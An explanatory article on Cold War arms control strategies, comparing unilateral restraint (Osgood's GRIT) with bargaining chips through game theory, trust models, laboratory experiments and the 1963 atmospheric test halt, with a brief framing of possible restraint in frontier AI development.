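# Unilateral restraint or bargaining chips: two arms control strategies and what they imply for AI talks

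## Two ways to get a rival to stop building

Arms control is the effort of rival states to limit the weapons they build, hold or use against each other. Treaties are its best-known result, but one side has to act before there is a treaty to sign. A government that wants its rival to stop building something dangerous can stop first and invite the rival to follow. Or it can keep building, perhaps faster than before, and offer to give up the buildup in return for concessions. American and Soviet leaders tried both during the Cold War.

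Stopping first is a unilateral initiative, a step of restraint that a state takes without waiting for an agreement, whether or not it asks the rival to respond. The state usually hopes the rival will reciprocate with a step of its own, which need not be identical or written into a treaty. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credit such initiatives with speed and flexibility. A government can act without years of talks, and two states with very different arsenals can each pick the cut that suits them. They also list drawbacks. The rival may do nothing, or dismiss the step as propaganda. There is usually no agreed verification, meaning a way to check whether the other side is doing what it said. A government can also reverse the step as easily as it took it.

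The other approach relies on bargaining chips, which are weapons, programmes or restrictions that a government keeps or builds at least partly to trade for a concession. They need not be new. Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, applied the term to ageing American bombers and troops stationed in Europe as well as to missiles still in development. A chip gives a government leverage, the ability to make the outcome without a deal worse for its rival or better for itself. Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, argues that Washington has forgotten this. By his account, the United States held its nuclear forces roughly level for more than a decade while asking Russia and China for talks, and both kept expanding theirs. Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, likens the repeated requests to letting a buyer know that you are desperate to sell your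 house.

Both approaches face the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safe make another feel less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but any fleet of that size could also raid a foreign coast or cut off a foreign colony, whatever the British intended. A government that builds a bargaining chip can alarm its rival in the same way, while one that stops first accepts some danger to itself to try to reassure the rival.

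### Three games

Whether either approach can work depends on what the two sides want, which game theory can describe compactly. Two players each choose to restrain or to build, without knowing what the other will choose. Each player then faces one of four outcomes: both restrain, both build, it builds while the rival restrains ("exploiting"), or it restrains while the rival builds ("being exploited"). The table gives one player's score for each outcome, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The orderings for the three games come from *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985). The scores are evenly spaced for convenience, and the exact thresholds worked out below depend on that spacing.

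| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a restrained rival | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Joint restraint | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Joint buildup | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Being exploited | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects would both get light sentences if they kept quiet, but each does better by informing on the other. In the arms version, if the rival holds back, a side scores 4 by building and 3 by holding back too. If the rival builds, it scores 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is one point better either way, so trusting the rival's intentions doesn't change the choice. Both sides build and score 2, though both would have scored 3 if neither had built.

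That holds for a single round, but arms races last for years. Suppose each side restrains itself for as long as the other does, and builds forever after a single breach. A side that cheats then earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time, so it gains one point now and loses one in every round that follows. With these numbers, a government gains by cheating only if it values each round at less than half the one before. The threat works only if the other side notices the breach, which is why Oye ties the power of reciprocity to the ability to tell cooperation from defection.

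In the assurance game each side likes joint restraint best, but builds if it expects the other to build. Oye and Jervis both call it the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. Here expectations decide everything. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. The average score from each choice is then:

- Restrain: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
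- Build: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint and building both average 2.5 points when *p* is one half, so restraint is the better choice if a player thinks the rival more than 50% likely to restrain. At 70%, restraint averages 3.1 points and building 2.7; at 30%, restraint averages 1.9 and building 2.3. Two governments that both want restraint above everything else can therefore end up in an arms race because each thinks the other only 30% likely to restrain. Saying so aloud makes matters worse because, as Jervis points out, a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to leave too.

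The 50% figure comes from the even spacing of the scores. If being exploited means ruin and we score it at −5 instead of 1, the order of preferences stays the same but the threshold rises to 87.5%. Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. He cites the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not will build at the first ambiguous sign.

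In Deadlock, a player scores two points more by building than by showing restraint, whatever the rival does, and prefers joint buildup (3) to joint restraint (2). Such a player would turn down even a perfectly verified treaty, and one such player is enough to produce a deadlock. Oye comments that "cooperation" then has no meaning, because there is no shared gain for even a clever negotiator to find.

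### What each strategy takes for granted

Once a state has visibly stopped building, its rival has a simpler choice between stopping too and carrying on. In the assurance game the rival scores 4 by stopping and 3 by carrying on, so it stops. In a prisoner's dilemma it scores 3 by stopping and 4 by carrying on, so it carries on unless it expects the first state to resume. In deadlock it scores 2 by stopping and 4 by carrying on, so it carries on. A government that stops first is therefore betting that its rival has assurance preferences, or at least that the rival cares about later rounds and knows it is being watched.

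The psychologist Scott Plous made the best case for that bet. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, describes a perceptual dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual reductions to every other outcome but each believes that the other would most like to arm alone. Both sides have assurance preferences but a badly mistaken estimate of *p*. Plous's remedy is a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives, similar to the plan for small, announced concessions that the psychologist Charles Osgood published in 1962. Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, found that disarmament initiatives drew significantly more cooperation from subjects in a perceptual dilemma than from subjects in a prisoner's dilemma, while a status quo strategy kept both groups competing. This is evidence that initiatives work better when both sides prefer mutual reductions, but it doesn't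 show which preferences a real government has.

Builders of bargaining chips are more pessimistic about the rival. They assume that it would rather build than agree, but that this preference can change. A rival in deadlock might value joint buildup at 3 and joint restraint at 2. If our own buildup makes the race so expensive or futile that the rival values joint buildup at only 1.5, it will prefer joint restraint to joint buildup. It would still most like to build while we hold back, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma and any deal will need verification, but a deal has become possible. Cooper argues similarly that either Cold War superpower would have preferred superiority to a stable balance, and that such states negotiate only when they are convinced that superiority is out of reach.

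A state can lose out by misjudging its rival's preferences in either direction. If it stops first and the rival has deadlock preferences, it scores 1 and the rival scores 4. If it builds bargaining chips against a rival with assurance preferences, it may push that rival's estimate of *p* below one half, and then both score 2 when both could have scored 4.

Cooper's criticism of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, shows how much depends on the guess about a rival's preferences. The group proposed that the United States renounce new tactical nuclear weapons, withdraw the ones it keeps in Europe, and then negotiate a treaty with Russia. Cooper replies that this order is backwards because Russia has at least ten times as many such weapons and would have no reason to accept limits once the United States had limited itself. He is right if Russian leaders have prisoner's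 dilemma or deadlock preferences, but he may be wrong if they keep the weapons mainly out of fear of American ones. Russia's large advantage makes his reading the more natural one, but it is still an assumption about what Russia wants.

### Why the game is hard to identify

The payoff table shows what follows from a set of preferences, but not which set a rival has. The rival's behaviour often doesn't show this either. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, note that an arms race requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to cutting back alone, and all three columns of the table meet that condition. They add that the two sides may not even be playing the same game.

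A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, illustrates the problem. W. G. Nicholson was weighing whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, when Russia might build one too. He thought the best outcome was a British railway alone, the second best was two railways, which would cancel each other out at great expense, and the worst was a Russian railway alone. He recommended building. Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis objects that this omission strongly biased the analysis. It also means we can't tell which of the three games his preferences fit, because all three rank exploiting the rival above joint buildup and joint buildup above being exploited, and differ only in where they rank joint restraint.

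Official statements are a poor guide as well. By May 1955 American and Soviet negotiators were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks then failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, examined declassified American documents and concluded that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. That makes the episode a case of deadlock, although it looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which mistrust keeps both sides from a shared gain. Soviet negotiators could not have consulted one of his sources, a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense to President Eisenhower, because it was not released in full until 1989.

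Oye, following the political scientist Harrison Wagner, recommends suspecting deadlock first in any conflict. Plous's work points the other way. The 1955 case is a reason to lean towards Wagner, since governments have strong incentives to say they want mutual disarmament, and surveys of politicians may partly reflect this. But it is only one case, and US government departments held different views in 1955. Evangelista stresses the links between coalitions at home and bargaining abroad, and a rival's preferences can change when a different faction wins the internal argument.

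### Disarmament, conditional steps and concessions

People often mean different things by unilateral restraint. Unilateral disarmament means giving up a weapon whatever the rival does. The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, one of the cases Bidgood and Revill study, is an example because President Nixon did not make it depend on a Soviet response. A conditional unilateral step also comes before any agreement, but the state asks for a response and keeps the means to resume if it gets none. A concession inside a negotiation takes effect only as part of an exchange.

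The physicist Richard Garwin proposed an unusually tangible conditional step in 1985, which Downs and Rocke quote. The United States would cut its nuclear forces by half, temporarily. Half the submarines would go to cruise in the Antarctic, half the bombers would go into storage, and bulldozers would pile twenty metres of earth over half the Minuteman missile silos. Washington would then give the Soviet Union six weeks to do likewise, and would make the cuts permanent if it did. (Garwin also wanted 400 new small missiles, so this was hardly a pacifist's plan.)

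In the games, a state that disarms unilaterally commits to "restrain" permanently, whereas Garwin's plan would have done so for six weeks. A negotiator who trades a concession for a verified one avoids the risk of scoring 1, but may wait years for the trade. Hayes wanted Washington to announce a schedule of withdrawals from Europe and publicly challenge the Soviet bloc to match them. He insisted that this was a bargaining strategy, not a call for unilateral disarmament. Critics object that a rival will accept such concessions and give nothing in return, which is a strong objection to disarmament but a weaker one to a temporary step.

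In the case of AI, rivals would stop building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train and run these systems on compute, processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. Those who might seek restraint include the governments of the United States and China, which have begun to talk about AI, and the companies competing to build the systems. People who want a slowdown fear that developers will soon build systems they cannot reliably control, or that criminals and hostile states will use them for cyberattacks and weapons. They want time to develop safeguards first.

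## Osgood's plan for small, announced concessions

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, a long series of small offers. Each would be much smaller than Garwin's later proposal, which would have staked half the American nuclear force on a single six-week offer.

Osgood told a student disarmament group at Harvard that the superpowers answered each hostile move with another, which confirmed each side's picture of the other as a bogeyman, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He thought this atmosphere made negotiation nearly hopeless, but he reasoned that a rival that copied hostile moves might copy friendly ones too. His evidence was slight. Moscow had recently released the airmen of an American RB-47 spy plane, Kennedy had repeated that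 U-2 spy flights were over, and editorials in both countries had softened. Osgood suggested that Washington might next withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early warning system two-way to show that it did not plan to strike first.

Both governments had made friendly gestures before, with little result. *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961), a journal article that sets out the GRIT idea, argues that this was because they did not announce the gestures in advance or say what response they would welcome, and because they used them against each other in the Cold War. GRIT is largely a set of rules for avoiding those mistakes.

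### The rules

The initiating government first announces the whole policy, because the rival could otherwise take a single concession for an economy measure or a trick. The government then announces each step before taking it, so that the rival knows what to watch for and the government loses face if it doesn't deliver. Each step should be a surprise until it is announced, according to the list of Osgood's ground rules in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine. Presumably a rival that saw a concession coming could discount it or claim to have forced it.

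The government carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. Waiting for a promise would bring back the stalemate that the plan is supposed to break. The government invites the rival to reciprocate but does not require it. The 1965 article *Unilateral Initiatives* makes the same distinction between urging a rival to reciprocate and insisting on it. A demand is harder for a rival to meet because complying looks like giving in.

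If the rival doesn't respond, the government keeps making concessions for a considerable time, even through crises elsewhere. Osgood assumed that public opinion inside and outside the rival country would eventually force a response. That was optimistic for the Soviet Union, where the government controlled the press. A better reason to persist may be that a large bureaucracy needs months to notice a change, argue about it and agree on a reply.

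The steps should also be easy to check. Osgood wanted deeds because he expected the other side to misunderstand words until deeds had made them clear. Ideally, the rival can confirm each deed with its own instruments.

Throughout, the initiator keeps enough nuclear and conventional force to retaliate. If it has misjudged the rival, it loses something but survives, so it needs less trust before restraining itself than a state that exploitation would ruin. Bidgood, in an article on reviving GRIT, notes that Osgood's 1980 version has ten criteria and puts much more weight than before on protecting the initiator if the rival defects.

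The government varies the kind of step and the place, moving between scientific, economic, political and military matters, so that it doesn't keep making concessions in one area. Finally, it matches later steps to the other side's response, taking a larger step if the response is generous and another small one if there is no response.

The hardest part is getting the size of each concession right. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), describes steps small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. *Unilateral Initiatives* warns against steps so large that the rival can't match them.

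### How GRIT differs from tit for tat

Tit for tat is a simpler way to reciprocate. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), which describes two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fourteen people entered programs in the first and 62 in the second. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both.

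Unlike rival governments, Axelrod's programs met with no history between them. If two tit for tat players are already building weapons, each will keep copying the other indefinitely. To break the cycle, one side has to show restraint before the other does, and under GRIT, a government chooses to go first.

A single round of restraint is not enough, even against a rival that wants to reciprocate. Suppose both sides are building, and A restrains once, then goes back to copying B's previous move. In the next round A builds, because B just built, and B restrains, because A just restrained. They then swap roles every round. If A restrains for a second round instead, both sides restrain in that round and continue to do so. With the prisoner's dilemma scores used earlier, A loses one point in the first round (1 instead of 2) and gains one in every round after it (3 instead of 2).

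That is the argument for continuing to make concessions when the rival doesn't respond, whereas tit for tat would stop at once. But against a rival that always builds, A loses a point every round until it stops making concessions, so Osgood's have to be small.

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments also had accurate information about each other's moves, which governments often lack. Suppose two sides playing tit for tat are both showing restraint, and A mistakes a civilian rocket launch for a missile test. A builds in reply, B copies that in the next round, and the two again take turns building, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second error may restore mutual restraint or lead both sides to build. If errors are random and equally likely in either direction, the four possible combinations of moves occur equally often in the long run, however rare the errors are. Half of all moves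 are then hostile, even though neither side meant to start a conflict.

Later work found that some forgiveness repairs this. In *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated many generations of competing strategies in which players sometimes erred. Tit for tat spread at first, but a more generous version that overlooked about one breach in three eventually replaced it. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod found that contrition also works, where a player who breaches by accident accepts the retaliation without hitting back.

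Forgiveness invites abuse, but we can calculate from the scores how much is safe. If we overlook a share *g* of breaches, a rival that always builds averages 4*g* + 2(1 − *g*), or 2 + 2*g*. With honest restraint, it would average 3. A patient rival therefore scores higher by showing restraint than by cheating, as long as we overlook fewer than half of its breaches.

GRIT includes some of this generosity, because the initiator carries on after a disappointing reply. Announcements help too, since a rival that knows what to look for is less likely to misread a concession. GRIT works less well when a real breach looks like a misunderstanding. An initiator determined to persist may take longer to recognise the breach than a tit for tat player, which retaliates against every apparent breach.

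### Why a rival might believe it

Osgood described what a friendly step should look like, but not exactly when a suspicious rival should believe it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd offered a theory of this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). He distinguishes trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones, which this section calls exploiters. A trustworthy state has assurance preferences, so it would rather match a rival's restraint than exploit it. An exploiter has prisoner's dilemma preferences, so it would rather exploit that restraint. Each state knows its own type but not the other's, and "trust" is the probability it assigns to the other being trustworthy.

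Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than states planning to exploit their rivals to take risks for mutual cooperation. Taking such a risk is a costly signal of trustworthiness.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is trustworthy, and needs that chance to exceed 50% before it will restrain itself on something important. The rival then takes a risky step that a trustworthy state would always take and an exploiter would take a quarter of the time. Out of 1,000 such rivals, all 300 trustworthy ones would take the step, and so would 175 of the 700 exploiters. The chance that the rival is trustworthy therefore rises to 300/475, or about 63%, which is high enough for the government to restrain itself.

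If exploiters always copied the step, all 1,000 rivals would take it and trust would stay at 30%. For the step to raise trust from 30% to 50%, no more than about 43% of exploiters can be willing to take it. If trust starts at 10%, reaching 50% requires that no more than about 11% be willing.

Why would an exploiter hold back? Kydd's model has two rounds, and the answer depends on how much is at stake in the first compared with the second. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain the model with scores equivalent to the assurance and prisoner's dilemma scores used earlier, each two points lower so that joint buildup counts as zero. Let *t* be the starting level of trust and *a* the size of the first-round stakes relative to the second. If only trustworthy states take the first step, each type can expect these totals over the two rounds:

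- A trustworthy state that takes the step: *a*(3*t* − 1) + 2*t*
- A trustworthy state that holds back: *at*
- An exploiter that holds back: 2*at*
- An exploiter that takes the step as a disguise: *a*(2*t* − 1) + 2*t*

The 2*t* at the end of the first and last lines is the reward for having looked trustworthy. A trustworthy state gets it through mutual restraint in the second round, while an exploiter gets it by cheating a rival that now trusts it. Comparing the lines shows that exploiters hold back if *a* is at least 2*t*, and that trustworthy states go ahead if *a* is at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

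| Starting trust | Smallest step that exploiters won't fake | Largest step that a trustworthy state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.25 |

A suitable step exists at every level of trust above zero, which is Kydd's answer to theorists who hold that states must always assume the worst of each other. The suitable steps get smaller as trust falls, as Osgood would have hoped, because an exploiter facing a very suspicious world expects few chances to cheat later, so even a modest sacrifice now deters it. But the range of suitable steps also narrows. At 30% trust, a government can be off by a factor of two and still choose a useful step. At 10%, it must choose a step worth between 20% and 25% of the later stakes, and I doubt that any foreign ministry can measure the stakes that precisely.

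The exact figures depend on evenly spaced scores and on there being only two rounds, but the lower limit is a real problem for cautious versions of GRIT. A government under pressure at home will prefer steps that require it to give up almost nothing. Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, recommends that Washington and Beijing each begin with low-cost unilateral actions, and most of her low- and moderate-cost suggestions need little more than statements by leaders. An American president who meant to exploit China could restate the commitment to a peaceful resolution over Taiwan just as easily as one who didn't. Her suggestion that the United States verifiably refrain from expanding missile defence in the Indo-Pacific is more informative. By "cost", however, Freeman mostly means political difficulty at home, while what matters in Kydd's model is the opportunity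 an exploiter would give up. The ideal step is therefore politically easy at home but would require an exploiter to give up a valuable opportunity.

### What the experiments found

Psychologists began testing GRIT in the laboratory in the 1960s. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick ran an early test in 1968, and Svenn Lindskold, who reviewed the research ten years later, continued testing the plan himself. In a good example of the method, Lindskold (1979), *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, 96 subjects each played 30 rounds against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, it continued to do so with some subjects, while with others it announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy with some retaliation. In the last ten, it cooperated every time with all subjects, so the experimenter could separate the effect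 of the conciliatory campaign from that of plain cooperation.

Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of real states. In both the experiments and the studies of states, general reciprocity combined with unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition usually won an adversary's cooperation. This strategy is close to a combination of tit for tat and GRIT. Players left to themselves sometimes find a similar mixture. In a 1972 thesis, Santa Barbara studied pairs of players in several games and used the term "cautious trust" for the mix of cooperative signals and firmness found in highly cooperative pairs.

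Yoder and Haynes ran the most direct test of Kydd's theory, with 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, and 8,046 observations. A computer paired the players at random and gave each one either assurance or prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Players knew their own payoffs and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The second round had up to a dollar at stake, and the first was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much. After the first round, each player saw the partner's move and guessed whether the partner was trustworthy.

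Steps with higher stakes revealed more about the players who took them, as Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. Players also revised their beliefs more after a higher-stakes step. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

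But players cooperated much less than the theory predicts. Across all levels of trust combined, two trustworthy players both cooperated in at most just over 40% of second rounds, and even with high initial trust the rate peaked at 54%. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80% of these pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at moderate stakes. Players declined to take the first step in 43.4% of the cases where a rational trustworthy player should have taken it, and this cost them money. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round was worth 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for holding back.

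The players who held back also judged their partners less accurately, guessing the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. A friendly move also raised their trust by less. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a disposition only some people have. If so, an initiative's success may depend partly on who leads the other side.

The subjects were undergraduates playing for a dollar, so the results may not apply to governments with nuclear weapons. Yoder and Haynes reply that if officials reason better than students, they should follow the theory more closely. The finding that larger sacrifices are more persuasive should then carry over, and officials might cooperate more often than the students did. I find the first conclusion more convincing than the second. Officials have experience, but they also answer to generals and legislators,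 and one person with a veto who assumes the worst may be enough to block a response.

The bigger difference is that the experimenters gave every player one of two known sets of preferences, told everyone the odds and reported each move accurately, while governments have none of that information. The experiment also left out parts of GRIT that might have raised cooperation, because players could not announce anything and had only one step in which to build trust. It is good evidence that the basic mechanism works in people, but we can't infer much from it about how often the mechanism would work between states.

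### Weakness, propaganda and necessity

The oldest objection to unilateral concessions is that a rival will take them for weakness and push harder. Osgood's answer was that the conceding state should stay armed, resist any attempt to exploit the concession, and say publicly that the policy was deliberate. Santa Barbara found that successful pairs combined signals with firmness, which gives this some support. Freeman observes that the stronger party typically makes the first move, which also helps, because a strong state's restraint is harder to mistake for exhaustion. A weak state can't dispel the suspicion of weakness by announcing its policy, because a government forced to retreat would also call its retreat a peace policy.

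A suspicious rival may accept that the concession is real and still dismiss it as propaganda, or as the act of a country that has run out of money. Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. The second explanation was plausible for Gorbachev's concessions because the Soviet economy was in serious trouble.

Kydd's arithmetic shows how much this kind of explanation weakens the signal. If the government with 30% trust thinks a hard-pressed exploiter would make the concession 80% of the time, its trust rises only to about 35%. The explanation removes most of the signal, but not all of it. A fourth equally informative step would bring trust to about 51%, which is a reason to keep going that doesn't depend on public opinion.

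Each step must provide separate evidence of the government's intentions, though. An exploiter that is short of money will cut its army, then its navy and then its air force, and its rival learns little about its intentions after the first cut. Osgood's rule about varying the areas is therefore important, because a shortage of money wouldn't explain letting in foreign inspectors. To convince its rival, a government should look for steps that no single selfish motive would explain together.

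Concessions will not persuade some rivals, such as the worst-case thinkers in Yoder and Haynes's experiment. To allow for this, Osgood said the initiator should risk little enough that it would not be seriously harmed if the rival ignored its concessions.

Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states whom Bidgood cites, raises a harder objection. Nothing in GRIT ensures that a state which kept its word on small matters will keep it on large ones, and the temptation to cheat grows with the stakes. In Kydd's model, too, when the first step is too small, exploiters willingly take it and wait to cheat in the second round. Osgood's rules limit the damage, since a state that has kept its forces can survive a betrayal, but they can't guarantee that the last and largest step is safe. At that point a government will probably want verification, which usually means returning to negotiations.

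## Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric tests

Advocates of GRIT often cite the summer of 1963. On 10 June President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and eight weeks later the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. Bidgood counts Kennedy's approach as an example of GRIT. The U.S. government has since declassified much of its record, so historians can examine whether the halt helped produce the treaty or only came before it.

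### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958, five years before Kennedy's halt, Nikita Khrushchev's Soviet government announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, describes the Soviet halt as conditional on the United States and Britain agreeing to do the same.

According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the announcement put President Eisenhower under heavy political pressure. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, wanted to keep testing to preserve the American lead. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva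 that summer to study how to monitor a ban. The day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three hurried through more tests in September and October before the moratorium began.

Khrushchev had received the response he asked for, but only after seven months, and the three governments never turned the moratorium into a treaty. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, Moscow announced that it would test again, and it exploded a bomb the next day. A Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that his government was reacting to Kennedy's military buildup and to the more advanced American weapons programme. By then, the United States had carried out nearly 200 tests and the Soviet Union 70.

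Kennedy ordered underground tests after the third Soviet explosion. "What choice did we have?" he asked his ambassador to the United Nations. "They had spit in our eye three times." The first American test yielded 2.6 kilotons, while analysts had estimated the first Soviet test at about 150. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of 50 megatons. The United States resumed atmospheric testing with a series in the Pacific from 25 April to 3 November 1962, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in those two years.

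A test series takes months to prepare, so Moscow had presumably decided to resume while it was still observing the moratorium. Any president who proposed a second halt would have to explain why Moscow wouldn't do the same again. When Kennedy proposed one, Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman who spoke for his party on test ban policy, called it a "soft policy". Going "hat in hand to Moscow" would be fruitless, he said in The Press' *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (1963).

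### Why inspections blocked a full ban

Negotiators spent most of the period from 1958 to 1963 seeking a ban on every kind of test, but they failed because they could not agree on underground ones. Instruments outside a country can detect an explosion in the atmosphere by its pressure wave, its electromagnetic pulse and the radioactive debris that drifts across borders. American acoustic sensors detected the first Soviet test of 1961 almost as soon as it happened.

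The rock around an underground test normally traps the debris, so distant instruments pick up only a seismic signal. A small explosion produces a signal similar to a small earthquake's. The Geneva scientists estimated that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, but only 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, argued that a government could also muffle its underground explosions.

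The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were enough, according to the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a declassified official history. An American mistake deepened the disagreement. In early 1959 the United States announced new data suggesting that far more Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the figures. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and their work was so secret that it took years for anyone to find the error.

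For some time the United States asked for about 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the roughly 100 unidentified tremors it expected on Soviet territory. Suppose a government carries out five secret tests in a year and inspectors pick tremors at random. With 20 inspections, they would have about a 67% chance of visiting at least one of the five sites. With seven the chance falls to about 30%, and with three to about 14%. Real inspectors would have done better, because intelligence would have helped them choose likely sites and there were fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than the United States assumed when it set the quota.

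By April 1963 the United States had reduced its request to seven inspections, and the Soviet Union was offering three. Kennedy was privately willing to accept five or six, but Khrushchev would not raise his offer because he regarded inspectors as spies. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower and his advisers had privately valued inspection as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers.

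A ban that left out underground tests would need no inspectors. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, pointed out in 1962 that under such a ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning only those in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. The Soviet Union quickly rejected both.

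### From the speech to the treaty

The diplomacy that led to the treaty began two months before Kennedy's speech. On 15 April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev offering to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow with authority to negotiate (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet*, 1963). Khrushchev had accepted by early June.

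Kennedy's *American University Commencement* address of 10 June 1963 announced both the talks and the halt. Kennedy said the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" and would not be the first to resume. He called the declaration "no substitute for a formal binding treaty". The pledge had no end date and required no promise from Moscow. It would lapse if any other state, including France or China on a literal reading, tested in the atmosphere. It did not cover American underground tests.

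Around 14 June Khrushchev mentioned a possible partial test ban to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister. On 20 June, ten days after the speech, American and Soviet negotiators agreed to set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* notes.

By 22 June, according to a State Department list of documents, Kennedy and Macmillan were writing to each other about a second suspicious event, possibly a nuclear test, near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, and about how to limit the damage if the news leaked. An underground test would not have broken Kennedy's condition, but it could have wrecked support for the talks at home. The two leaders went ahead with their plans for Moscow, whereas a strict tit for tat player would have retaliated if it took the event for a breach.

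On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. When the talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections, which ended any chance of a full ban. W. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, then concentrated on a limited ban. The Soviets accepted the Western draft of August 1962 with two exceptions. On 17 July the Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted a clause on withdrawal.

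The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and their governments signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. It came into force on 10 October, four months after Kennedy's speech.

### Etzioni's case for the halt

In a well-known 1967 article, "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued for treating these events as a test of GRIT. Like Osgood, he expected friendly gestures to draw matching ones, and he thought the lower tension would make substantial agreements easier to reach.

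Etzioni counts the speech and the halt as the first American initiative. In response, the Soviet press printed the speech in full, and the authorities did not jam American radio broadcasts of it. Moscow stopped opposing a plan to send UN observers to Yemen, and Washington stopped opposing full status for Hungary's UN delegation. On 15 June Khrushchev welcomed Kennedy's speech and said the Soviet Union had halted production of strategic bombers. The hotline and the treaty followed. In the autumn Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the moon and approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union, and both countries backed a UN resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

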